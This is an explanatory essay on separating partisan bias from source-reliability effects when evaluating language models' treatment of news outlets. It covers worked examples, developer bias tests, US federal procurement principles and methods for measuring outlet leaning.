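# Separating Partisan Bias from Source Reliability Judgments in Language Model Evaluations

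## Why a gap between left and right outlets is hard to interpret

A language model that answers a question about an election has to draw on somebody's reporting, and it may favor some publishers over others. If it rates right-leaning news outlets as less trustworthy than left-leaning ones, or cites or selects them less often, or does the reverse, the gap may reflect political bias. But a model that marks down unreliable sources without regard to their politics will produce the same gap wherever unreliable sources are more common on one side.

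### Where models judge sources

In the simplest case, a user asks a model directly how credible a news site is. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) tested this with nine models and more than 7,000 sites.

Models also choose between articles, for instance when an app asks a model to pick one of several stories about the same event. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) set up this choice in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, using left, centre and right articles from the news aggregator AllSides. Sometimes a model must choose between two reports that contradict each other, which *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines.

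Finally, chatbots with web search cite pages in their answers. Their training ends well before polling day, so current information about a race has to come from pages they find at the time. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited on the 2026 US Senate races. Grok read the New York Times heavily, while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

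A result from one of these settings may not hold in another. Khan and colleagues compared how a model ranked sources when asked with the ranking implied by its choices between near-identical texts. How closely the two rankings matched varied widely across models and kinds of source. So a model's stated opinion of an outlet is weak evidence of how it will treat that outlet's articles.

### The terms

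An *outlet* is a publisher of news, which most datasets identify by its web domain. Its *political leaning* is where it sits between left and right, regardless of how accurate its reporting is. Its *reliability* is how often its reporting is accurate. Measuring reliability directly would mean checking everything an outlet publishes, so researchers use a *credibility rating*, a score that a person, an organisation or a model gives an outlet as an estimate of its reliability.

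Leaning and reliability are different properties, and researchers can measure them using different sources. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) took reliability from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites from 0 to 100. It took leaning from DomainDemo, a dataset that scores more than 129,000 domains from -1 (shared only by Democrats) to +1 (shared only by Republicans), based on who shared their links on Twitter from 2011 to 2022. That scale has no obvious meaning outside the United States. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) took both scores from one organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. If its raters tend to think worse of outlets on one side, the two scores can become correlated as a result.

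The *raw gap* is the difference between a model's average treatment of left-leaning and right-leaning outlets before any adjustment. The treatment might be a rating, a selection rate or the share of claims the model accepts. Audits of search report something close to this gap. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* found that, on its queries, the sites that every engine cited were left of centre on average. That could reflect a preference for the left, but it could equally reflect the choice of queries, which outlets had published anything relevant, or the engines' attention to quality.

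A *confounder* is a factor linked to both political leaning and the model's judgement, which can produce a gap that leaning did not cause. Reliability is the obvious candidate here, but Khan and colleagues found that an outlet's age and follower count also affect models' choices, though not in a consistent direction. If the outlets on one side are older or more widely followed, that difference alone could produce a gap.

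### A gap without any use of politics

Suppose a model accepts 80% of the claims it reads from reliable outlets and 40% of the claims it reads from unreliable ones, whatever their politics. Take ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets, each supplying the same number of claims. Eight of the left outlets are reliable, and five of the right outlets are. The model then accepts:

- from the left, 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72% of claims
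- from the right, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% of claims

The raw gap is 12 percentage points, and political side played no part in any decision.

For a model of this kind, the gap equals the difference between its acceptance rates for reliable and unreliable outlets (40 points here) multiplied by the difference between the two sides' reliable shares (0.3 here). A model that was better at identifying unreliable outlets, accepting 95% of claims from reliable outlets and 5% from the rest, would have a raw gap of 27 points, while a model that could not tell them apart would have none. Treating a smaller raw gap as better would therefore rank the second model above the first.

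The figures are invented, but a similar imbalance appears in ratings of US outlets. Among the sources that Yang and Menczer studied, left-leaning ones tended to have higher expert ratings. Those ratings don't prove that the left-leaning sources were more accurate, because the experts could be wrong in a way that favours one side.

### Three explanations

A raw gap against the right, then, has three broad explanations, and the same three apply with the sides reversed.

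In the strict sense, *partisan bias* means that a model treats two outlets differently because one is on the left and the other is on the right, even though they are equally accurate and nothing else relevant to their accuracy differs.

One possible explanation for the gap, used in the worked example, is that the model responds to reliability. It discounts outlets that get things wrong, and more of those outlets are on the right.

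**The reliability ratings may themselves be biased.** Raters may score right-leaning outlets lower than their accuracy warrants. A model may absorb these ratings, or the reputations behind them, from its training text and act on them. An evaluator who uses the same ratings to check the model's fairness would then miss the bias. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) studies how models that read both images and text treat news brands. It compares models with Media Bias/Fact Check, but counts agreement only as alignment with one professional standard because the rating is contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

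A slanted measure of reliability can hide a difference in how the model treats the two sides. In a modified version of the example, eight of the ten outlets on each side are in fact reliable, but the raters wrongly class three of the reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable. The model follows the raters, so it accepts 40% of those three outlets' claims when it should accept 80%. Overall, it still accepts 72% of claims from the left and 60% from the right. An evaluator who compares outlets with the same rating finds no difference between the sides and concludes that the model is unbiased. But among the outlets that are in fact reliable, the model accepts 80% of claims from the left and only 65% from the right.

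The table compares this case with some others. All the numbers are made up, and the ratings are correct in every row except the third.

| What the model does | Left claims accepted | Right claims accepted | Raw gap | Gap between outlets with equal ratings | Gap between outlets of equal reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses reliability only | 72% | 60% | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses political side only | 72% | 60% | 12 | 12 | 12 |
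| Follows ratings that wrongly mark down three right outlets | 72% | 60% | 12 | 0 | 12 on average |
| Uses reliability, and takes 5 points off every right outlet | 72% | 55% | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Uses reliability, and adds 12 points to every right outlet | 72% | 72% | 0 | -12 | -12 |

Comparing outlets with equal ratings distinguishes a model that uses politics from one that uses reliability. But a model that uses reliability and a model that follows slanted ratings both show zero gap between equally rated outlets, so this comparison can't distinguish them. Only the last column can, and it depends on a quantity nobody observes.

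The explanations can also hold together, as in the fourth row, where 12 of the 17 points come from reliability and 5 from politics. A model can therefore respond to reliability and still have a partisan bias, and that bias may account for only part of the gap. Evaluators are most likely to miss the case in the last row, where there is no raw gap even though the model favours the right by 12 points. There is some evidence that real conclusions shift in this way. Khan and colleagues report that inferences about models' political bias change substantially once the analysis includes their preferences for particular outlets, though those preferences also need explaining.

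### What developers' own tests cover

AI companies test their models for political bias, and they have both commercial and political reasons to do so. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). The usual method is to ask a model about the same topic from opposing political sides and compare the answers.

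Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a direct test of even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories, and one pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A second model grades whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The grader was a Claude model, which is a reason to doubt the scores, though GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time. The prompts mostly concern US politics, and each test stops after one answer.

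OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers, checking whether they dismiss the user's view, amplify the user's slant, present political opinions as the model's own, cover one side selectively or refuse without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts made answers less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

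Anthropic has continued to use its test through 2026. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Both Mythos models were tested without a system prompt, the instructions a company usually gives a model before a conversation. The improvement came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and for arguments to persuade the user of a position.

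These tests vary the side a user speaks from or wants argued, but not who published a claim. OpenAI excluded web search because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic tested whether its models started a web search (Opus 4.7 did so for 92% of the election questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%), but not which outlets they then read.

Adding outlet names to the prompts would not be enough, because fairness requires something different for outlets. It makes sense to expect equally good answers when two users ask for the best case for opposing policies, but treating two outlets equally makes sense only if they are equally reliable, which is the point in dispute. The politically blind model in the worked example could score 100% on paired prompts and still show its 12-point gap. It could accept claims from both sides at the same rate only by ignoring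 reliability or favouring the right. The grading of evidence in Anthropic's test comes closest to measuring how a model treats sources, since a model that distrusts one side's outlets might offer thinner support for that side's case. But a low score would not show whether the model had discounted good sources or found fewer of them.

### The order of the work

Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so anyone evaluating a model's source judgements has to begin by choosing one. That choice determines, among other things, whether a model that faithfully follows slanted ratings counts as biased. The evaluator then has to measure where outlets lean and how reliable they are. Reliability is harder to measure, and requires examining what expert ratings capture, why people dispute them, and whether raters drawn from both political sides give a better measure.

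An evaluator can use those measures to adjust the gaps in existing data. Adjustment cannot correct errors in the ratings or account for unrecorded confounders, so experiments are also needed. The simplest experiments hide an outlet's name or swap it for another while keeping the text the same. But a real name signals both an outlet's political side and its reputation for accuracy, so further experiments have to vary political side, track record and the truth of the claim separately. Search-connected systems need separate tests after that, because the pages a search returns limit what the model can cite. What an evaluator can claim about a model depends on how many of these steps the evidence covers.

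## Deciding which effect counts as partisan bias

One invented model uses reliability and also takes 5 points off every right-leaning outlet. It accepts 80% of claims from reliable left-leaning outlets and 75% from reliable right-leaning ones. The figures for unreliable outlets are 40% and 35%. Three evaluators could correctly calculate political gaps of 5, 17 and 45 points for this model because each measured a different effect.

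### Three effects

The 45-point drop comes from showing the model the same text under two outlet names. Acceptance is 80% under the name of a reliable left-leaning outlet and 35% under the name of an unreliable right-leaning one. This difference is the *total effect of an outlet's identity*. It includes the effects of everything the model associates with the name, such as politics, track record, age and fame, and it depends heavily on which outlets the evaluator picks. When both outlets are reliable, the drop is only 5 points. An editor might well want to know how much their paper's name lowers acceptance, but the total effect is a poor measure of political bias.

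The 5 is the *effect of leaning at equal reliability*. It compares outlets that are equally accurate but differ in their politics, so it matches the strict definition of partisan bias.

The raw gap is 17 points, and 12 of them would remain if the model stopped penalising right-leaning sources. Those 12 points are *unequal results from a neutral rule*, which American employment lawyers call disparate impact. Voters may still reasonably object if a chatbot's election answers draw almost entirely on one side's press, whatever the cause. But that complaint is about the range of sources, and it has a different remedy. The developer would look for more good outlets on the thinly represented side and leave the model's standard of accuracy unchanged.

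An evaluator has to choose among these effects before collecting data, because each needs different data. Measuring the effect of identity requires keeping the texts fixed while changing their labels. Measuring the effect of leaning requires a reliability measure for every outlet, and enough reliable and unreliable outlets on both sides to compare. Measuring unequal results requires a sample that resembles the mix of outlets that comes up when the model is used. Matching the two sides on reliability would remove the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

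Choosing the effect after seeing the results also makes it easy to pick the answer one prefers. Someone who wanted to clear the model that adds 12 points to every right-leaning outlet could report its raw gap, which is zero.

### When politics itself causes the errors

Holding reliability equal removes the 12 points that come from accuracy. How to interpret that removal depends on why the two sides differ in accuracy.

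Suppose that news sites founded in the last ten years lean right more often, because the market had more room there, and also have less money for fact-checking. The founding date then affects both leaning and accuracy, and politics causes none of the errors. In this case reliability is a confounder, because leaning did not produce it.

Suppose that editors want one party to win, so they publish favourable stories without a second source. Their partisanship causes errors, and the errors cause the model to distrust the outlet. Reliability is then a *mediator*, a step on the path from the outlet's leaning to the model's judgement.

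The model behaves identically in both cases, with a raw gap of 17 points. Leaning caused only 5 of those points in the first case but all 17 in the second, where 12 came from its effect on the errors and 5 from the model's own penalty.

An evaluator who wants the total effect of an outlet's leaning should adjust for founding date and money. If reliability is a mediator, the evaluator should not also adjust for it, because that would remove part of the effect. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model penalises politics itself should hold reliability equal whether or not it is a mediator. Partisan bias in the strict sense is therefore 5 points either way, and nobody has to settle why one side's outlets make more mistakes. This is a good practical reason to prefer the strict definition, since both explanations probably apply in part to most outlets.

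Holding reliability equal can distort the measured effect of partisanship. Suppose partisanship lowers accuracy and a large newsroom raises it. Among equally accurate outlets, the more partisan ones will then tend to have larger newsrooms, which offset the accuracy lost to partisanship. If the model also favours large newsrooms because they are famous, it will appear to favour partisan outlets, or a real penalty against them will look smaller than it is. The evaluator can remove this distortion only by recording newsroom size too.

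### Taste and group averages

Economists who study hiring distinguish two reasons an employer might treat equally able applicants differently. In *taste-based discrimination*, the employer dislikes a group and will hire a less able applicant to avoid hiring from it. In *statistical discrimination*, the employer has no such dislike but cannot see each applicant's ability, so estimates it from the average for the applicant's group.

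The 5-point deduction resembles a taste, since it applies even to outlets whose record the model knows. The statistical kind could arise in a model that knows only an outlet's political side. In the running example, eight of the ten left-leaning outlets and five of the ten right-leaning ones are reliable. The model might therefore accept 72% of claims from any left-leaning outlet and 60% from any right-leaning one, which are the averages for the two groups when each outlet is judged on its record.

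Each side as a whole gets the percentage it should. But a reliable right-leaning outlet gets 60% when its own record would justify 80%, while an equally reliable left-leaning outlet gets 72%. The 12-point gap comes from what other outlets published. More careful reporting would not raise the right-leaning outlet's percentage, because the model does not take the outlet's own reporting into account.

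Using political side does improve a model's guesses when it has no other information, which is the defence of this practice, but the improvement in this example is small. If the model gave every outlet the overall average of 66%, its typical error (the root mean square) would be 19.1 points. Using political side reduces that to 18.1, but it also creates a 12-point difference between outlets with identical records.

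An evaluator should count this as partisan bias, because the two outlets are equally accurate and the model separates them by side. The effect is still worth reporting separately from taste, because evidence about each outlet's accuracy can shrink it but would not change a taste. Suppose reliable outlets get 90% of their claims right and unreliable ones 60%. A model that uses group averages initially gives an unknown left-leaning outlet an 80% chance of being reliable and a right-leaning one a 50% chance. If it then sees ten checked claims from each, all correct, those probabilities rise to 99.6% and 98.3%, and the difference shrinks from 30 points to about one.

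This defence assumes that the model is right about each side's average reliability. If it overestimates how unreliable one side is, the discount is inaccurate even for the group as a whole, and the defence fails.

### How a judge with no political motive builds politics into ratings

Mistaken beliefs of this kind can arise without anyone wanting to favour a side. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) presents a model of news in which readers care only about the truth and outlets care only about profit. In the model, some fact favours either the left or the right. A high-quality outlet always learns which side the fact favours and reports it accurately. A normal outlet has good but imperfect information and may misreport what it learns. Readers usually cannot check the fact themselves, so they judge an outlet's quality by what it reports.

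A reader who already has a view will think better of outlets that agree with it. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper has poor information. The same reasoning applies to politics.

In a simplified version, a judge gives a fact 80% odds of favouring the left. The judge also knows that a source is equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin flip. An always-right source would report for the right 20% of the time, by the judge's reckoning, and a coin flip would do so 50% of the time. After one report for the right, the chance that the source is accurate is

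(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%.

Replacing 0.2 with 0.8 in the same calculation gives 62% after one report for the left. The judge has applied Bayes' rule correctly and has no wish to help either party, yet now rates the two sources 33 points apart.

The effect builds up over a series of facts if the judge applies the same 80% to each and never learns the truth.

| Reports the judge has seen | Chance the source is accurate, in the judge's view |
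|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One for the left | 62% |
| One for the right | 29% |
| Eight for the left, two for the right | 87% |
| Five for each side | 10% |
| Ten for the left | 99% |

These ratings are only as good as the assumption that the facts on these topics favour the left 80% of the time. If they do, a perfectly accurate source will typically produce the eight-to-two record and receive the 87% rating. If the facts favour each side equally often, a perfectly accurate source will typically produce the five-to-five record, and the judge will be 90% sure that it is a coin flip. A source that reports for the left every time, regardless of the facts, is rated 99%. A more suspicious judge might allow for such mouthpieces as a third type, as likely at the outset as each of the other two. That judge would give ten straight reports for the left a 90% chance of coming from a mouthpiece, but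 would still give the accurate source with the five-to-five record only a 10% chance of being accurate.

So what a rater believed about the facts before reading, and how often anyone checked them, matter more than whether the rater has a political motive. Checking helps a great deal because, if the judge later learns the truth, one correct report raises the judge's trust in the source from 50% to 67%, whichever side the report favoured, and one wrong report lowers it to zero.

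Gentzkow and Shapiro cite survey figures that fit this account. Nearly 30% of self-described conservatives thought they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, against less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. Psychologists often take such patterns as evidence that people prefer news they agree with, but Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that readers who only want the truth would produce them too, so the figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

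In the model, outlets respond to this in a way that makes some of them less accurate. Suppose readers are 80% sure the left is correct, a normal outlet's information is correct 90% of the time, and nobody checks the reports afterwards. Readers expect a high-quality outlet to report for the left 80% of the time, but an honest normal outlet would do so only 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Out of every 100 reports, 26 would favour the right, and the normal outlet has to switch 6 of those (23%) to the left to pass for high quality. Here the audience's politics causes false reporting, so reliability acts as a mediator. Gentzkow and Shapiro find that the distortion shrinks when readers can verify reports or when rival outlets can expose a false one. They note that local sports columnists, whose forecasts readers can check within days, do not excessively favour the home team.

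Later work shows how large the effect on trust can become. In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (2024), people learn which sources to trust by comparing reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly take to be free of political bias. In the simplest case, a person's trust in a source settles at

trust = α + (b × β) / a.

Here α is the source's true accuracy and β is its political bias, while a is the accuracy of the person's own reasoning and b is that reasoning's political bias. All four are correlations, and positive values of β and b indicate a right-leaning bias.

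Suppose a person's own reasoning is weak (a = 0.2) and leans slightly right (b = 0.1). A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 gets a trust of 0.6. A strongly right-leaning source with half that accuracy (α = 0.3, β = 0.7) gets 0.3 + 0.07/0.2 = 0.65, so this person prefers it to the neutral one. A source that is as accurate as the right-leaning one but leans just as far left gets -0.05. A bias of 0.1 therefore produces a gap of 0.7 between two equally accurate sources. With better reasoning (a = 0.8), the gap would be less than 0.2. The gap is larger for weak reasoners because the formula divides by a, which means that people who know they are poor judges treat even faint agreement with their own conclusions as strong evidence.

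Reading more widely does not necessarily fix this. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be about as large among people who see a diverse range of sources as among people who see only their own side's.

The paper is about people, and a language model may not learn trust by the same formula. But the person's "own reasoning" can also be any source they take on faith, such as scientists or a favourite newspaper. A model that judges outlets by comparing them with what is typical in its training text could make the same mistake if that text leans slightly to one side, and so could an evaluator who compares outlets with one trusted set of ratings.

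### Whether a model should consider the source at all

Michele Loi of the University of Milan argues against *source-independence* as a general rule. Under this policy, who makes a claim never affects how a model assesses it. A developer might adopt it if judgements of sources go wrong this easily. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) contrasts it with a policy that lets a model consider sources, but only by explicit rules that others can inspect and dispute.

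The case for source-independence is strong wherever the model can check the claim itself. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it. The policy is also easy to test, because any change in the rating when only the source's name changes is a violation. It also keeps unknown outlets from being judged by the reputation of their political side.

News, however, is mostly testimony. A model that reads a report of what a senator told colleagues behind closed doors can't inspect the event, so it has to rely partly on who is reporting it. Loi argues that ignoring the source in such cases discards evidence. Some of that evidence concerns expertise and access, and some concerns what the speaker stood to lose by making the statement. When a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, or a conservative institute argues for a carbon tax, the statement may deserve extra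 weight because the speaker had reasons not to make it. This holds only if the speaker really made the statement and lost something by doing so.

Current models seem to have no settled policy. In an exploratory audit of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, Loi presented arguments about German and Swiss policy under different names. Sonnet 4 gave 0.65 out of 1 to an unattributed argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing. The score fell to 0.60 under the name of Saskia Esken, a politician from the centre-left SPD, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance. In another run, an unexpected position raised the score instead. An argument for loosening the limit went from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because such a change of mind suggested severe economic pressure. The audit only suggests a pattern, since each conversation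 showed the model several names in turn and earlier scores may have influenced later ones. Loi's later preregistered experiment also found source gaps that change with the content of the argument.

Loi proposes separating three judgements: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on this subject, and how likely it is that the source said it. If Esken seems unlikely to defend the borrowing limit, that is a reason to question the attribution but not to rate the argument lower. Loi also requires that a model's predictions of what a source would normally say be based on documented commitments and track records, never on stereotypes, which rules out judging an outlet by the average of its political side.

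The weakness of this position is that it's hard to audit. Loi accepts that two systems following the same norms could reach different verdicts, and leaves turning the norms into testable standards for later. A model with a real partisan bias could describe its discounts as vigilance, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise. Writing the rules out in full in advance might help, but Loi doubts that this is possible, because how much a speaker risks by breaking ranks varies so much between institutions and positions.

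On balance, models should be allowed to consider which news outlet a report comes from, within limits that an evaluator can test. A model should use an outlet's own record where it has one, and should rely on the content alone where it can check the content. Evaluators need to take particular care when testing a rule that gives extra credit to statements against interest, because the rule uses political side as an input. A model that applies it evenly will give more weight to a right-leaning outlet's report of a Republican scandal than to its report of a Democratic one, and will do the reverse for left-leaning outlets. An evaluator who tested only stories about Democratic scandals would therefore find an apparent bias against the right. If the test included equal numbers of stories about each party's scandals, the two effects should cancel.

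### What the US federal principles require

American agencies face this choice when they contract for language models. The July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles for the models they buy. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

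The principles can conflict when applied to sources, depending on what neutrality means. Truth-seeking assumes that a model can tell reliable information from unreliable. In the running example, a politically blind model that does this accepts claims from the right 12 points less often. This model fails if neutrality means equal results. The developer could close the gap by adding 12 points to every right-leaning outlet, but this would violate both principles, because it would be a partisan judgement and would make the model less accurate. If neutrality means equal treatment at equal reliability, the blind model satisfies both principles.

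Even on that reading, truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict. If a model has only an outlet's political side to go on, using the average reliability of outlets on that side makes its guesses slightly more accurate, but it also means treating equally reliable outlets differently because of their politics. The choice of ratings can also cause disagreement. A developer who builds in scores from a company such as NewsGuard, whose ratings are politically disputed, may see this as a step towards accuracy, while a critic may see it as encoding an ideological judgement. The order does not settle which of them is right. Its ban covers only what developers encode intentionally, so a slant that a model picks up from its training text may fall outside it. The order also directs that vendors be able to meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, specifications and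 evaluations, which suggests that an openly stated rule about sources would be more likely to comply than a hidden one.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires new contracts for language models to include terms on both principles and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. Agencies that want more than the minimum documentation may ask a vendor for the results of its bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics. They may also ask for features that make a model cite its sources. Prompt pairs do not measure how a model treats outlets, and citations show which outlets it used but not whether it chose them fairly.

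Both principles remained in force in late 2026, but agencies applied them differently. A Pentagon memo of October 20 called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, loosened the requirements in a new contract clause that took effect on October 19. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause keeps most of the truth-seeking wording as a duty to make "reasonable efforts". The clause drops the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", a term to which several commenters had objected.

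The government nevertheless reserves the right under that clause to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. A contract could therefore depend on which effect an agency measures. Comparing raw acceptance rates would show a 12-point bias in the politically blind model, while comparing equally reliable outlets would show none.

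## Measuring the political leaning of outlets

To compare equally reliable outlets on the left and the right, an evaluator first has to decide which outlets belong on which side, and the answer can depend heavily on the method. *A Measure of Media Bias* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) placed the news pages of the Wall Street Journal slightly to the left of the average Democrat in Congress. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2020) used the Journal's Twitter account as its example of a centre-right source.

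Some methods measure what economists call *slant*, the political leaning that shows in what an outlet reports and the words it uses. Others measure the politics of an outlet's audience or rely on professional raters. Any of these methods can unintentionally measure differences in quality as well.

### The groups an outlet quotes

Groseclose and Milyo scored 20 American outlets by comparing them with members of Congress. They used the scale on which Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, rates legislators by their votes. A higher score is more liberal. The average Democrat in Congress scored 84 and the average Republican 16, and Groseclose and Milyo put the average voter at 50.

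"A Measure of Media Bias" (Groseclose and Milyo, 2005) counts how often members of Congress and news stories cited the same 200 think tanks and policy groups, using the congressional record from 1993 to 2002. It leaves out editorials and any citations that criticised a group or gave it a political label. If the New York Times cites one group twice as often as another, the method gives the newspaper the same political score as a legislator who does the same.

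With many groups, this takes a statistical model. The chance that a legislator with score x cites group j is proportional to

exp(a_j + b_j × x).

Here b_j is how much the group's appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal, and a_j is its appeal to speakers of any politics, which might come from a reputation for good research. The same formula applies to outlets, except that x is unknown and the model finds the value that best fits the outlet's citations.

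Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of the average voter. The New York Times scored 73.7, close to the Democratic senator Joe Lieberman (74.2), and the Wall Street Journal's news pages scored 85.1. The two outlets to the right were Fox News' *Special Report* (39.7) and the Washington Times (35.4). Groseclose and Milyo stress that the scores do not measure accuracy or honesty.

Quality can still affect the scores, because the method assumes that a_j is the same for reporters and politicians. Nyhan (2012) argues in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* that reporters may seek out subject experts more than politicians do, and that more of the recognised experts may work at left-leaning groups. An outlet that chose sources only for their quality would then look liberal.

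The published estimates show roughly how large this error could be. The value of b_j is 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and zero, by construction, for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Suppose these were the only two groups, and reporters' preference for Brookings's research doubled their ratio of Brookings to Heritage citations. That would add ln 2 / 0.038, or about 18 points, to an outlet's score. A centrist outlet would move from 50 to 68, to the left of the Washington Post (66.6). With dozens of groups the error would be smaller, unless the groups with the best research were mostly on the left.

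Groseclose and Milyo had often heard this objection, so they added three indicators of how scholarly a group is. The average outlet score moved by less than three points. Nyhan replies that several conservative groups have copied the outward signs of scholarship, such as calling their staff "fellows". The indicators put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation.

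Media Matters' *Former fellows at conservative think tanks issued flawed UCLA-led study* makes the broader objection that an outlet can quote the same group as a legislator without sharing the legislator's politics. In the data, for example, legislators who cited the American Civil Liberties Union had an average score of 49.8, which would make it a centrist group. Conservatives liked its opposition to a campaign finance bill, and Republican Senator Mitch McConnell alone supplied more than an eighth of its citations.

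### The phrases an outlet uses

In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) scored 433 daily newspapers by how much their language resembled that of congressional Republicans or Democrats. They took two- and three-word phrases from the 2005 Congressional Record, dropped those that were too rare or too common in newspapers, and kept the 1,000 that best separated the parties. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. That year the Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", compared with 1.3 times as often in the Washington Times.

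For each phrase p, they calculated how its share of a legislator's phrases changed with George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the legislator's district or state. This gave an intercept a_p and a slope b_p. If f_p is the phrase's share in a newspaper, the newspaper's slant is

Σ b_p (f_p − a_p) / Σ b_p².

A phrase whose use is unrelated to politics has a slope of zero and does not affect the result. The result estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

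The politics of a newspaper's potential readers explained about 20% of the variation in measured slant. Ownership explained about 4%, which was not statistically significant. An evaluator therefore shouldn't label every newspaper in a chain with its owner's politics.

The measure is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, whose politics they already knew, the correlation was 0.61. Squaring this gives 37%, so they suggest that the other 63% of the variation in measured slant among newspapers is probably noise. If those errors are random, an evaluator who relates a model's trust in newspapers to the newspapers' measured slant will estimate an effect only about 37% as large as the true one.

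The subjects an outlet covers can also make it look partisan under this method. Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded the Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. A large share of its matches came from the phrase "African American", which in Congress strongly predicts a liberal speaker. Careful wording can have a similar, smaller effect. "Estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so a newspaper that always uses legal names will look a little more Democratic.

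Phrase counts also miss other forms of slant. *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias* (2011), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, lists endorsements, soft interviews and coverage of political rallies as examples.

Nyhan considers phrases a better starting point than think-tank citations. Groseclose pointed to the agreement between the two measures as evidence that differences in expertise don't matter in practice, but that agreement depends heavily on which outlets are compared. Nyhan calculates a correlation of 0.36 across the six outlets that both studies scored. The correlation rises to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal, whose phrase counts may have included opinion articles by mistake, and falls to −0.90 if the Washington Times is left out instead.

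### Reading articles without the outlet's name

Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, had online workers read more than 10,000 political articles from 15 major US outlets without telling them the source. The workers rated how favourable each article was to Democrats and to Republicans. The average ratings placed the outlets in a familiar order from left to right, but the differences were small. Most coverage favoured neither party, and outlets showed their leaning mainly by criticising one side more than the other.

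Hiding the outlet's name stops a worker's opinion of Fox News from directly affecting the score. The method still assumes that ordinary readers recognise slant and can't guess the outlet from its style. The quality of the reporting can also affect their judgements. Readers may see a careless article as partisan. An accurate report of a Democratic scandal is unfavourable to Democrats, so an outlet that uncovers such scandals will look further to the right.

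Readers of a single article also can't see what the outlet left out. Groseclose and Milyo think omission is the main form of slant, with hundreds of omissions for every dishonest report. Budak and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the topics that outlets covered, but that comparison doesn't detect facts missing from a story. The method is also expensive to extend from 15 outlets to the thousands that a chatbot might cite.

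### The people who share an outlet's links

Audience scores don't require anyone to read an outlet's content. The leaning scores that Yang and Menczer used came from Robertson and colleagues, who matched over half a million Twitter accounts with US voter records and looked at which sites each party's supporters shared. In *DomainDemo*, Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025) did the same with more than 1.5 million accounts.

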